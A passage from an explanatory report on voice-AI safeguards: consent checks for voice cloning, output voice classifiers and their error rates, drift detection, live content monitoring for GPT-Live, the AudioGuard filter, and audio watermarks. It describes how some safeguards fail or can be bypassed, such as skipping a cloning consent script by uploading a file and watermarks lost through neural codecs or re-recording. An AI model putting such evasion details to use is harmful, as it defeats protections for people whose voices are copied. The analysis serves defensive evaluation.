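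Speechify has since asked customers to read out a script, but Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that this safeguard doesn't work. The program allegedly never checks what the speaker said, so any words will pass, and a customer can skip the reading by uploading a file. The advocacy group's testers report that they cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone deliver the message of a fraudulent robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. These are one side's allegations, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. OpenAI and xAI say that they do check the words against the script. A customer would not see this difference on the screen, but reading a script aloud offers little protection if nobody checks the words.

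### When anyone can download the model

Every layer of OpenAI's system depends on OpenAI running the model. An open-weight model's trained weights are public, so anyone who downloads it can write the system message, choose the voice sample, and retrain the model or delete any check that came with it.

The start-up Sesame released its speech model CSM-1B this way in March 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use with few restrictions. According to The Decoder's *Sesame AI shows off impressive voice assistant, has open-source plans* (2025), the model can clone a voice from one minute of audio. The only safeguard was a set of guidelines in which Sesame asked people not to clone voices without permission or create misleading content. These may influence a developer who wants to stay within the rules, but a fraudster can ignore them.

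The Decoder concludes that open development has made the caution of companies such as OpenAI largely ineffective. That is reasonable for fraud, since a criminal can use another program if ChatGPT refuses. But it doesn't apply when ChatGPT itself starts speaking in a user's voice, because OpenAI can prevent that regardless of what other companies release.

Developers of open models can still make it easy to require consent. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" and provides example code. A website that offers cloning to the public could adopt it, although anyone running the model at home could leave it out.

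### The quarrel over Sky

A preset voice recorded by a hired actor can still sound like someone else. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a preset voice called Sky, which had been in ChatGPT since September 2023. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

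Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress and was never meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice. The Washington Post later reported, based on documents and interviews, that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson.

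Speech researchers at Arizona State University compared Johansson's voice with Sky for the broadcaster NPR. Their software rated her voice as more similar to Sky than those of 98 percent of the roughly 600 actresses they compared, but it often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as more similar still. Speaker embeddings measure how alike two voices are, which doesn't establish whether a company intended the resemblance.

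American courts have taken that intention into account. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the singer Bette Midler had refused to appear in a car advertisement, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court ruled that Midler could sue under Californian law, even though the backing singer had used her own voice. Altman's approach to Johansson makes the two cases look alike, but the reported date when OpenAI hired its voice actor is the strongest evidence that they differ.

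No layer of the preset system would have caught the problem, because Sky was itself an approved voice. If OpenAI's account is right, the actress consented, the sample was hers, and the model and its classifier worked as OpenAI intended.

### What the law protects

Consumer Reports noted in its March 2025 petition, *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!*, that no US federal law specifically banned making an AI copy of someone's voice without consent. Fraud was already illegal, whatever technology the fraudster used, but the copying itself was mostly a matter for the states.

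Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use and covers simulations as well as recordings. It also applies to makers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. An assistant with nine preset voices seems to fit that description poorly. A cloning service is a more plausible target, and the Consumer Federation of America invokes the act against Speechify, along with digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington.

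The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas and require online platforms to remove such replicas when notified.

State privacy law may also limit where companies offer cloning. xAI sells custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois. It gives no reason, but Illinois has an unusually strict biometric data law that requires companies to get consent before collecting a voiceprint.

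In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that Lovo, one of the services in the Consumer Reports test, sold clones of their voices under invented names. They had recorded scripts for clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr, who told them the recordings were for research or for testing radio advertisements. They allege that these clients worked for Lovo.

In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, but not the general sound of the speaker's voice. He let the plaintiffs go ahead with claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on deceptive business practices and the commercial use of a person's voice. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling gives developers of preset voices a reason to state in the actor's contract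 exactly what the model may do with the recordings.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-detectable form, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. These rules address deception more than ownership of a voice. A properly labelled clone could still imitate someone who never agreed to it, and that person would have to rely on other laws, such as national protections of personality or the EU's data protection rules.

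### The costs of a fixed list

A short list of preset voices serves some languages badly. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent in certain languages. In a forum thread, *Gemini Live API Default Voice*, a developer complained that all of Gemini's listed voices sounded like foreigners trying to speak Thai. Choosing no voice gave a nearly native accent, but the developer then couldn't be sure the voice would stay consistently male or female. This matters in Thai, where men and women use different polite particles and words for "I". One complaint cannot establish how widespread the problem is, but it shows how limiting voices to control identity can also affect grammar.

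Custom voices do not yet solve this for GPT-Live. OpenAI supports custom voices with English accents only, although it accepts spoken consent in 16 languages.

People who have lost their speech have more at stake, because they may use a synthetic voice to talk to their family, and they would share a preset voice with millions of strangers' assistants. In 2024, OpenAI described how doctors in Rhode Island had used its voice-cloning program, Voice Engine, to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They used audio from a video she had made for a school project.

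Today's consent checks would prevent some people who have lost their speech from recreating their own voice. xAI lists people who can no longer speak among those who could benefit from custom voices, yet it requires the speaker to read a passphrase aloud and says customers cannot clone a voice from an existing recording. OpenAI also requires a spoken consent sentence. Someone with a progressive illness could record the required words and a good sample while they can still speak, if they learn of the service in time, but someone who has lost their speech in a stroke and has only old videos could not meet these requirements.

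The rule that shuts this patient out also stops a scammer from copying the voice of somebody's grandson from a video. A company could make an exception when a doctor confirms the patient's identity and the patient agrees in writing or with an eye-tracking device. Its staff would have to review each case by hand, because a scammer could also invent a patient.

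## How does an output voice classifier work, and how good is it?

The output voice classifier was the last safeguard against GPT-4o speaking in the wrong voice. OpenAI ran it while the model generated audio and blocked the output if the voice did not match the chosen preset.

OpenAI has not published the classifier's design. Research on speaker recognition suggests how an engineer would probably build one.

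### From sound to a decision

A typical design works like this:

1. Before any conversation, the developer computes a speaker embedding from a recording of the assigned voice, to serve as the reference.
2. As the model generates speech, the program cuts the audio into short overlapping windows. They might be two seconds long, with a new one starting every half-second.
3. A neural network computes an embedding for each window.
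4. The program calculates the cosine similarity between each window's embedding and the reference.
5. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the program stops the audio and ends the conversation.

The check needs little computing power. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight embedding networks, each of which has 4 to 18 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model.

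A detector of AI-generated speech could not replace this check, because the assistant's approved voice is also AI-generated. The program has to identify whose voice it is.

Burke, Raj and Kinahan (2026), in *Target Speaker Identification*, built something close to this design for hearing aids, which could use it to amplify one chosen person in a group. Their program separates the speakers in a live audio stream and compares each one with a registered voice. They registered the voice of Ira Glass, host of the podcast *This American Life*, and tested the program on 17 episodes. Each comparison needed two half-second chunks of audio, so decisions came about a second late. In a separate test on recorded audio, the results improved as the reference recording of Glass got longer, but levelled off at about a minute.

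With a similarity threshold of 0.30, the program recognised a median of 56 percent of Glass's speech, and 91 percent of the audio it labelled as his was correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 let it recognise 68 percent of his speech, but only 78 percent of the audio it labelled as his was correct. The overall accuracy of 91 to 93 percent doesn't reveal this trade-off, because Glass is silent for most of each episode and accuracy also counts every moment when the program correctly ignores someone else.

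An assistant that failed to recognise its own voice 44 percent of the time would constantly cut itself off. But checking an assistant's voice is easier, because the program receives the generated audio directly, without room noise or other speakers. The developer also knows every approved voice in advance and can train the network on hours of each.

### Why short windows cause mistakes

A shorter window lets the program react sooner to a switch. But half a second of speech holds only a syllable or two, so its embedding depends heavily on which sounds the speaker happened to make.

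Researchers usually measure the cost with an equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the program rejects recordings of the same person as often as it accepts recordings of different people, then report the error at that point. Yin and colleagues did this for their own network, FineSpeaker, and for others including ECAPA-TDNN, an established one:

| Length of speech | FineSpeaker, English | ECAPA-TDNN, English | FineSpeaker, Chinese |
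|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 0.7% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 2 seconds | 1.7% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| 1 second | 3.8% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Half a second | 9.1% | 18.6% | 21.0% |

The gap between the English and Chinese error rates shows that a rate measured on one set of recordings may not hold for another. Because the two sets come from different collections, the gap isn't evidence that Chinese speakers are harder to tell apart.

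An output classifier can use a long reference even when its windows are short. *DAME* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, with a five-second reference and a one-second test clip. A standard network's error rose from about 1 percent on whole recordings to 4.3 percent, and training designed for varying lengths reduced it to 3.3 percent. With a full-length reference, *ERes2NetV2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reached an error of 0.98 percent on three-second clips and 1.48 percent on two-second clips, so networks of this quality existed when OpenAI was testing GPT-4o.

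Training a network for short clips can make it worse at longer ones. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard network's error rose from 2.4 percent at three seconds to 18.4 percent at one second. Retraining on one-second clips, and using an archive of voice features to make up for missing detail, cut the one-second error to 8.3 percent, but the new system did worse than the original at three seconds. A developer therefore has to choose the window length before training, or train more than one network.

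### How long would a wrong voice last?

Suppose a program uses two-second windows and starts a new one every half-second. After the model switches voices, the first window that contains only the new voice ends between 2 and 2.5 seconds later. At 150 words a minute, the model could say about six words in that time. The program may react sooner, since a window mostly in the wrong voice can also fall below the threshold. But a half-second slip fills at most a quarter of any window, so the approved voice around it may hide it.

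The user doesn't necessarily hear all six words. If a turn-based model generates speech faster than the speaker plays it, the program can check some of the audio before anyone hears it. A full-duplex model must keep adjusting to what the user is saying, so it can't generate speech far ahead, and less of its audio can be checked before playback. OpenAI hasn't said how much audio, if any, GPT-4o's classifier could check before playback.

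The program also makes many decisions in one conversation. If it checks the assistant's voice every half-second, five minutes of speech means about 600 checks. An error rate of 1.5 percent per check, roughly what Chen, Zheng and colleagues achieved with two-second clips, would produce about nine false alarms. The developer could reduce false alarms by lowering the similarity threshold, but this would let more wrong voices through.

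Another option is to end the conversation only after three mismatches in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three at any given point would be 0.015 × 0.015 × 0.015, or about 3 in a million. Over 600 checks, that would mean roughly one false alarm in 500 conversations. Waiting for the third mismatch would add another second's delay.

The errors would not be independent, though, because neighbouring windows in this example share 1.5 seconds of audio. A laugh or an unusually high-pitched word that causes one error will probably cause another. *Active Voice Authentication* (2020), an earlier study of continuous voice checking, notes that successive windows from one utterance are not independent tests. It used one-second windows as a compromise between accuracy and delay. A developer can't tell from the error rate on single clips how often a classifier will wrongly interrupt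 people, and has to measure this over whole conversations.

### The scores for GPT-4o

OpenAI's scores date from August 2024, and its later system card for GPT-Live has no equivalent scores. The scores are for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

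OpenAI concluded that its system caught 100 percent of "meaningful deviations" from the assigned voice, and that the remaining risk was minimal. It labels the scores as performance "over a conversation", which suggests it counted conversations rather than windows.

The test set contained speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt in its answer, and various human recordings. The clips with a voice from the prompt come closest to unintended voice imitation. Two preset voices made with different actors are probably easier to tell apart, so a test made up mainly of preset voices could produce perfect recall while revealing little about imitation. OpenAI doesn't give the proportions of each type of clip.

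It also does not give the size of the test set or the share of deviations in it. It does not define "meaningful", although a footnote on the same sentence explains what a system voice is. A deviation might count as meaningful if a listener would notice it, if the voice resembled a real person's, or if it lasted long enough to matter. OpenAI's list of test material does not include gradual speaker drift or single-word slips.

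### What a precision of 0.96 could mean

Precision depends on how many normal clips the test contains, so a very good classifier and a rather poor one can get the same score. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

Suppose the English test had 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal clips. With a recall of 1.0, the classifier raises 1,000 correct alarms. If x is the number of false ones:

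0.96 = 1,000 / (1,000 + x)

This gives an x of about 42, so the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of the normal clips.

Now suppose the model deviates in 1 of every 10,000 real conversations. A million conversations then include 100 deviations. If the classifier catches all 100 but still flags 4.2 percent of the normal conversations, it also raises about 42,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 400 is correct, even though precision in the test was 0.96.

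But if the precision of 0.96 came from real traffic, or from a test with the same proportion of deviations, there would be only about 4 false alarms alongside the 100 correct ones. The table shows how much depends on the missing information, assuming a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in the test throughout.

| Normal clips per deviation in the test | Normal clips wrongly flagged | False alarms per million real conversations |
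|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | about 41,700 |
| 100 | 0.042% | about 420 |
| About 10,000 | 0.0004% | about 4 |

If the top row were accurate, the system would end about 1 normal conversation in 24. OpenAI and its customers would surely have noticed that, which suggests that the real rate was lower, but no published count confirms this.

For languages other than English, a precision of 0.95 implies about a quarter more false alarms than in English, if the mix of clips was the same. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might disconnect more conversations than necessary in those languages, and called this a problem of product quality and usability. Someone speaking Thai or Polish to the assistant would be cut off by mistake slightly more often than an English speaker.

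The strength of the evidence from a perfect recall score also depends on the number of trials. The limit of about 3/n given earlier for rare voice switches applies here too, so a perfect score on 300 independent trials is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With only 30 trials, the miss rate could be about 10 percent. In the example above, a 1 percent miss rate would let through 1 wrong voice per million conversations, and a 10 percent rate would let through 10. If many of the test clips came from the same few speakers, the trials would not be fully independent, and the uncertainty would be greater.

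### Detecting a voice that changes gradually

Speaker drift, a gradual change in the synthesized voice, is harder for a classifier to detect than a sudden switch to another person's voice. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of detecting drift without a reference recording of the assigned voice.

Their program divides an utterance into three parts and computes an embedding for each. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the first and second embeddings and between the second and third. It puts these two numbers, but not the audio, in a prompt to a large language model, which must answer "same" or "different" and briefly explain its choice.

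Real examples of drift are rare and hard to label, so the researchers made their own. They produced 128 samples, each between 9 and 40 seconds long, and had people check them. There were 32 of each type:

- one speaker throughout;
- one speaker with changes in speed, pitch or background noise;
- an abrupt change from one speaker to another;
- a gradual cross-fade between two speakers.

GPT-4o, used here as a text model, was the most accurate, at 89.5 percent, or about 13 mistakes in 128 samples. Claude 4 reached 83.4 percent, and Qwen 3 was the least accurate of the five language models, at 69.5 percent.

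The researchers also report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). GPT-4o scored 0.91, while a simple rule that reported drift whenever either similarity fell below 0.90 scored 0.62.

That comparison makes the language model look better than it should. Half the samples contained drift, so a program that always answered "different" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67. The simple rule scored lower than this, so it is a weak baseline. The paper also lists a threshold of 0.960 beside GPT-4o's result. Since the language model was given only two numbers, a stricter fixed threshold might have achieved much of the same improvement without a language model.

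Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using cosine similarity. They assume that similarities have a higher average when the speaker stays the same than when the speaker changes. If Δ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of these averages, and σ measures how much the scores vary, they derive this limit:

P(error) ≤ 4 exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

The error is at most about 4.4 percent if Δ is three times σ, and at most about 0.13 percent if Δ is four times σ. If Δ equals σ, the formula gives a limit above 100 percent, which doesn't constrain the error. The proof also holds only if extreme scores are very rare, as they are in a normal distribution, and the stated limit on variance doesn't guarantee this.

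In the experiment, no single similarity threshold could separate samples with one speaker from samples with drift. Some single-speaker samples scored as low as 0.77, while the lowest score for a sample with drift was 0.80.

Comparing neighbouring parts can also miss gradual changes in long conversations. A similarity of 0.97 between one part and the next corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between their embeddings. If the voice kept changing in the same direction, four such steps would add up to 56 degrees, and the last part's similarity to the first would be only 0.56, even though each neighbouring pair still had a similarity of 0.97. Comparing each part with a fixed reference would reveal the change.

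A classifier could still miss slight drift. In Nvidia's drift test, a threshold of 0.6 would have passed the unfamiliar voices on both the first and fourth turns. A developer could track the downward trend in the score instead of waiting for it to fall below the threshold, and could do this after the conversation if the calculation was too slow to run live.

### What counts as the same voice?

OpenAI's promise to catch "meaningful deviations" depends on someone being able to tell when a voice has changed enough to matter. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) studied how people make that judgment. It collected 124,876 answers from 1,290 listeners about 9,800 pairs of recordings, using the voices of 100 public figures. For each pair, listeners heard the two recordings, separated by a beep, and said whether both came from the same speaker.

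| Pair of recordings | Listeners who heard different people |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 10% |
| Two separate real recordings of one person | 31% |
| A real recording and an AI clone of one person | 41% |
| Real recordings of two people | 74% |
| A real recording and an AI clone of someone else | 73% |

The percentages are shares of all responses, so people who took part more often count for more.

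Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be different people in 41 percent of responses. They made the same mistake with 31 percent of the pairs in which both recordings were real, so cloning added about ten percentage points. People's voices vary from one occasion to the next, and strangers often mistake that variation for a change of speaker. Listeners also judged about a quarter of the pairs from different people to be the same person, though Tang and Groh had made those pairs harder to tell apart by choosing speakers of the same gender and similar age and accent.

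The researchers also blended cloned voices in different proportions. When the first speaker's voice made up at most 10 percent of the blend, 24 percent of the answers were "same". This rose to 37 percent for blends of about half and half, and to 50 percent when the first speaker made up more than 90 percent. Even an unblended clone reached only 55 percent. There was no point at which most people agreed that one voice had become another, so whoever sets a classifier's threshold has to choose a cutoff within a gradual change.

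Software and people disagree about where that place should be. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models by comparing their similarity scores with the listeners' answers. The best model, resemblyzer, explained 61 percent of the variation in those answers that wasn't due to chance.

Resemblyzer matched the listeners' opinions at least as well as four other models did, even though it was worse at identifying who had actually spoken. Its equal error rate on pairs of real recordings was 12 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the others. A developer could therefore choose the model with the fewest identification errors and still get a classifier that allows speech users hear as another person's, or blocks speech that sounds normal to them.

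Some networks did poorly on both measures. One version of wav2vec 2.0, the kind of network that gave the best result in Huang and colleagues' drift experiment, had an error rate of 32 percent on VIPBench's real recordings. Wav2vec 2.0 learns general features of speech from recordings that aren't labelled by speaker. A network trained to recognise speakers might have made the drift detector, or the simple threshold it was compared with, more accurate.

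In VIPBench, at high similarity scores, listeners were less willing to accept a pair containing synthetic speech as the same speaker than the results for real recordings would predict. Developers should therefore set the threshold by testing the assistant's own output, because a threshold based on human recordings may let through generated speech that users would hear as a different person.

These findings may not apply directly to a voice assistant. All the speakers were American public figures, and nearly all the clones came from one commercial system. The recordings averaged 11.6 seconds, much longer than a classifier's windows. In 78 percent of trials, the listener could not name the first speaker. People who use an assistant every day know its voice well and may notice smaller changes, though they may also be more forgiving when it sounds excited or tired. Ten listeners supplied 30 percent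 of the answers, but excluding them did not change the ranking of the models.

### Knowing whose voice it is

A classifier that compares speech only with the assigned voice can flag a switch without identifying the new voice. It can therefore catch a switch to the user's voice, another preset or a voice learned in training. But the similarity score alone is not enough to distinguish harmless variation in the assigned voice from an imitation of the user.

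To tell them apart, the developer could also compare the output with the user's voice. This safeguard against the misuse of people's voices would require computing a speaker embedding, or voiceprint, for every user, including the many whose assistant never imitates them.

A developer might instead compare the output with a list of protected voices, such as those of well-known actors. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested this kind of matching on clones of professional voice actors made with several programs, using a simple similarity threshold to decide whose voice each clone was. The method matched clones to the wrong people and missed some of the actors whose voices had been cloned. Matching against a long list is harder than checking one assigned voice, because each added voice is another chance for a false match.

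## What other checks run while a model is speaking?

The output voice classifier checks whose voice an assistant is using, but not what the assistant says. An assistant using the right voice can still read out dangerous instructions or encourage a user's plan to self-harm. Developers therefore need other checks that catch harmful content during the conversation.

### Why speech is hard to stop in time

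A text chatbot can briefly hold back a paragraph while a filter checks it, but speech reaches the listener word by word and can't be withdrawn once heard.

Whether a sentence is harmful may depend on its last word. "Mix the bleach with" is the start of ordinary cleaning advice if the next word is "water", but mixing bleach with some other household products produces a toxic gas. A filter that acts on the first four words will interrupt a lot of good advice, but if it acts after the fifth, the listener will already have heard the full instruction.

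The check also takes time. Suppose a program needs one second after a phrase ends to transcribe it, classify it and stop the audio. At 150 words a minute, the assistant says two or three more words in that second. The developer would have to delay all speech by about three seconds to keep the listener from hearing any of a five-word phrase, two seconds for the phrase and one for the check. GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second on average, so its replies would take roughly ten times as long to start.

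Turn-based models give developers more time to check a reply before the user hears it. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for its turn-based voice models, describes checks that run on the transcript of a reply after every 100 characters, which is about seven seconds of English speech. The model usually produces the transcript faster than the user hears the words, so the check can often stop a reply before the harmful part plays. If the model writes 100 characters in two seconds and the check takes one more, the program can block a phrase that the user would have heard after five seconds, but the user would still hear a harmful phrase in the first few words.

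With a turn-based model, a developer can also check the user's request before letting the model reply. GPT-Live may start speaking while the user is still talking, and it cannot generate speech far ahead of what the user hears.

### GPT-Live's possible responses

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live lists what the system can do when it detects potentially unsafe content, from either the user or the model. From mildest to most severe, the responses are roughly:

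1. It steers the model towards a safer answer.
2. It interrupts the reply.
3. It plays a spoken safety message.
4. It shows support resources as text, which in conversations about self-harm can include a crisis helpline.
5. It ends the voice conversation, in higher-risk cases.

OpenAI does not rank the middle three, and the system can presumably combine them. OpenAI also mentions monitors that can end calls about biological or chemical weapons, and it may degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

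A range of responses makes sense because false alarms have different costs. Let p be the probability that a conversation is really unsafe, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding by mistake. Responding is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose H is 20. Steering a harmless conversation by mistake might do 1 unit of harm, so the system should steer once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. Hanging up by mistake might do 20 units of harm, so the system should hang up only once p exceeds 50 percent. The harm could be greater if the user is in distress and has nobody else to talk to.

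OpenAI has not published its thresholds, how quickly the live checks act, or how often they miss something or raise a false alarm. It also has not said whether the checks use transcripts, audio or both.

### What developers can add

OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 available to outside developers on 10 September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Its developer guide, *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, explains how a live check can work. The developer's server joins the conversation through a second connection and receives a running transcript of both speakers. A small, fast model checks the transcript while the conversation continues. If it finds a problem, the server sends GPT-Live an instruction, such as to stop speaking immediately, refuse briefly and wait.

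This relies on the model to correct its own mistake. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* warns that the model may respond before it has used all of a new instruction. The transcript also arrives in uneven fragments, which can delay the check. To be sure the sound stops, the developer has to cut it off in the user's audio player or in a relay between the model and the user.

An assistant's actions are easier to stop than its speech. If a caller asks a bank's assistant to transfer money, the server can hold the transfer until a check has passed. OpenAI advises developers to keep such actions blocked if the check fails or takes too long.

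Developers who need to approve speech before anyone hears it can hold the audio back and release it in segments, which delays the reply. The program divides the speech at pauses, but the model may pause halfway through an answer, so a segment can pass the check and turn out to be harmful once the rest arrives. The words of a discarded segment also stay in the model's record of the conversation, so the model may later refer to advice that the user never heard. For most applications, OpenAI recommends monitoring the transcript while the conversation continues.

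A check on the transcript still misses harms that exist only in the sound. But the second connection also carries copies of the audio, so a developer could check that too.

### How AudioGuard combines sound and words

AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, does both. One part, SoundGuard, analyses the sound wave using ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-recognition network mentioned earlier, with a small classifier added. It gives each of its cues a score between 0 and 1. The cues include the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and sounds such as gunfire and screams.

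The other part, ContentGuard, transcribes the speech with the recogniser Whisper and passes the text to a filter based on Google's Gemma 3. The filter covers 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation. The researchers prepared it for transcription errors by turning some of its training text into speech and back into text, which raised its accuracy on the words of the speech clips from 90 to 94 percent.

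AudioGuard then applies rules to the scores. With s for the sound scores, c for the content scores and τ for the thresholds, a rule applies when:

s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every content risk l in the rule

Suppose a developer wants to block misinformation spoken in a public figure's voice and sets thresholds of 0.6 for the voice and 0.5 for the misinformation. The scores below are invented.

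| Recording | Public figure's voice | Misinformation | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of a senator gives the wrong election date | 0.82 | 0.74 | Yes |
| The same clone reads the weather forecast | 0.82 | 0.05 | No |
| An unknown speaker gives the wrong election date | 0.10 | 0.74 | No |
| A poor clone of the senator gives the wrong date | 0.55 | 0.97 | No |

The last recording gets through because a very high score for one risk cannot make up for a slightly low score for another. The developer could add a second rule that sends any recording with a misinformation score above 0.9 to a human reviewer, whoever is speaking. AudioGuard applies its rules in order of priority, and each one can allow a recording, block it or mark it for review.

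This design lets a developer see which scores caused a block and change a rule without retraining either part. But the voice cue works only for people on the list, so AudioGuard would not recognise the cloned voice of somebody's grandson, or an assistant that had begun speaking in its user's voice.

### How good is AudioGuard?

Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard and the large models on AudioSafetyBench and four other tests, again requiring the right answer for both the sound and the words. The last row of scores is the average for those four tests. Three of them come from other research groups, but two of AudioGuard's designers helped create the fourth, AdvWave.

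| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs clips | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average of four other tests | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Delay per recording | 1.42 seconds | 3.25 seconds | 2.54 seconds |

AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by 48 percentage points on the speech clips in AudioSafetyBench but by only 4 points on the four other tests. The difference fits the earlier suspicion about a test written by the system's own designers. It does not prove that the AudioSafetyBench result is inflated, because the four other tests mainly cover dangerous requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which Gemini 3 already handles well.

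The instructions may also have disadvantaged the other models. The researchers asked them to name any celebrity they heard and to answer in an exact two-line format. A model trained not to name people from their voices would lose marks for following that training.

The inconsistency in AudioGuard's ElevenLabs scores, described earlier, is probably a typing error in the score for sound alone. Each of the other five models has the same scores in the paper's table for sound alone as in its table for sound and words together, and AudioGuard's combined score of 0.890 also appears in two other tables.

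The non-speech clips have a similar problem, which matters more. These clips contain no words, so the combined score should equal the score for sound alone. AudioGuard's two scores nearly match, at 0.876 and 0.875, although the paper's text gives 0.815 for sound. But Gemini 3 scores 0.749 in one table and 0.573 in the other, so AudioGuard leads it by either 13 or 30 points, depending on the table.

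On the speech clips, the combined score equals the sound score for all six systems. That is possible only if each system judged the words correctly every time it judged the sound correctly. This seems unlikely for Audio Flamingo 3, an open model that got the words right only 52 percent of the time. The researchers may have mistakenly repeated the sound scores as the combined scores. If so, the accuracy figures for sound and words imply a real combined score between 0.77 and 0.83 for AudioGuard, and between 0.29 and 0.36 for Gemini 3. AudioGuard's lead on this test would still be large.

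AudioGuard is weaker in languages other than English. Its text filter, trained only on English, had an F1 score of 0.86 in English, 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi. Background noise had a smaller effect, lowering the combined score on the speech clips from 0.83 to 0.79.

The delays are not directly comparable. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two include network time. They also ran AudioGuard on finished recordings, whereas in a live conversation it would first have to collect some speech. If it collected speech in three-second pieces, it would respond to a harmful word at the start of a piece about 4.4 seconds later, after the assistant had said about 11 words. At that speed, AudioGuard is better suited to checking a recording before a voice-cloning service accepts it or a text-to-speech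 program delivers it than to interrupting a conversation.

### Marking the audio for later

A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in a recording afterwards, so it cannot stop a model from saying a harmful sentence. OpenAI adds one called SynthID to GPT-Live's speech.

According to Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID, the program marks audio in three steps. It converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then makes small changes to the picture, choosing ones that people cannot hear, and turns the picture back into sound.

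OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio that July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* describes a public tool that checks whether an uploaded file carries the company's watermark. A detected watermark means that OpenAI's software very probably generated the audio. If the tool finds none, the result is inconclusive, because the watermark may have been lost or the audio may come from another company's model, which the tool does not cover.

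If GPT-Live accidentally imitated a user's voice and a recording of it spread, a watermark would be evidence that the user never said those words. A watermark would help less during a suspicious phone call, because the person receiving it would have to record the call and upload the file, and might already have sent money to a scammer by then.

A watermark also has to survive as people compress, edit and share the recording. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested three other watermarks. After ordinary MP3 or AAC compression, software still detected each of them in more than 96 percent of clips. Neural audio codecs, which turn speech into tokens and back, did more damage. After processing with one such codec, software detected each watermark in at most 7 percent of clips. Brulec and colleagues point out that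 these codecs discard whatever a listener does not need, which includes an inaudible watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) also found that common watermarks held up well under ordinary edits but badly under neural codecs, and that changes of speed caused problems for every method it tested.

Watermarks are also vulnerable to re-recording, in which a recording is played through a loudspeaker and captured with a microphone. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against many kinds of distortion, including re-recording, and none withstood them all. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) presents a newer watermark but does not guarantee that it survives re-recording.

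None of these studies tested SynthID. Google DeepMind claims that its watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but its examples do not include re-recording. A victim's recording of a scam call may have passed through a phone network, a loudspeaker and a second phone's microphone. There appear to be no published figures for how often SynthID is still detectable after that.

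## Can a model tell who is speaking or what they are like, and should it say?

A voice assistant receives the user's voice along with the words, and often the voices of other people in the room. Software can use those voices for four different tasks:

- Speaker identification finds a name for an unknown voice.
- Speaker verification checks a claimed identity, as when a bank compares a caller's voice with the one it has on file.
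- Diarisation separates the speakers in one recording, so that meeting notes can attribute each remark to "speaker 1" or "speaker 2" without naming anyone.
- Trait inference draws conclusions about a speaker, such as their accent, age or income.

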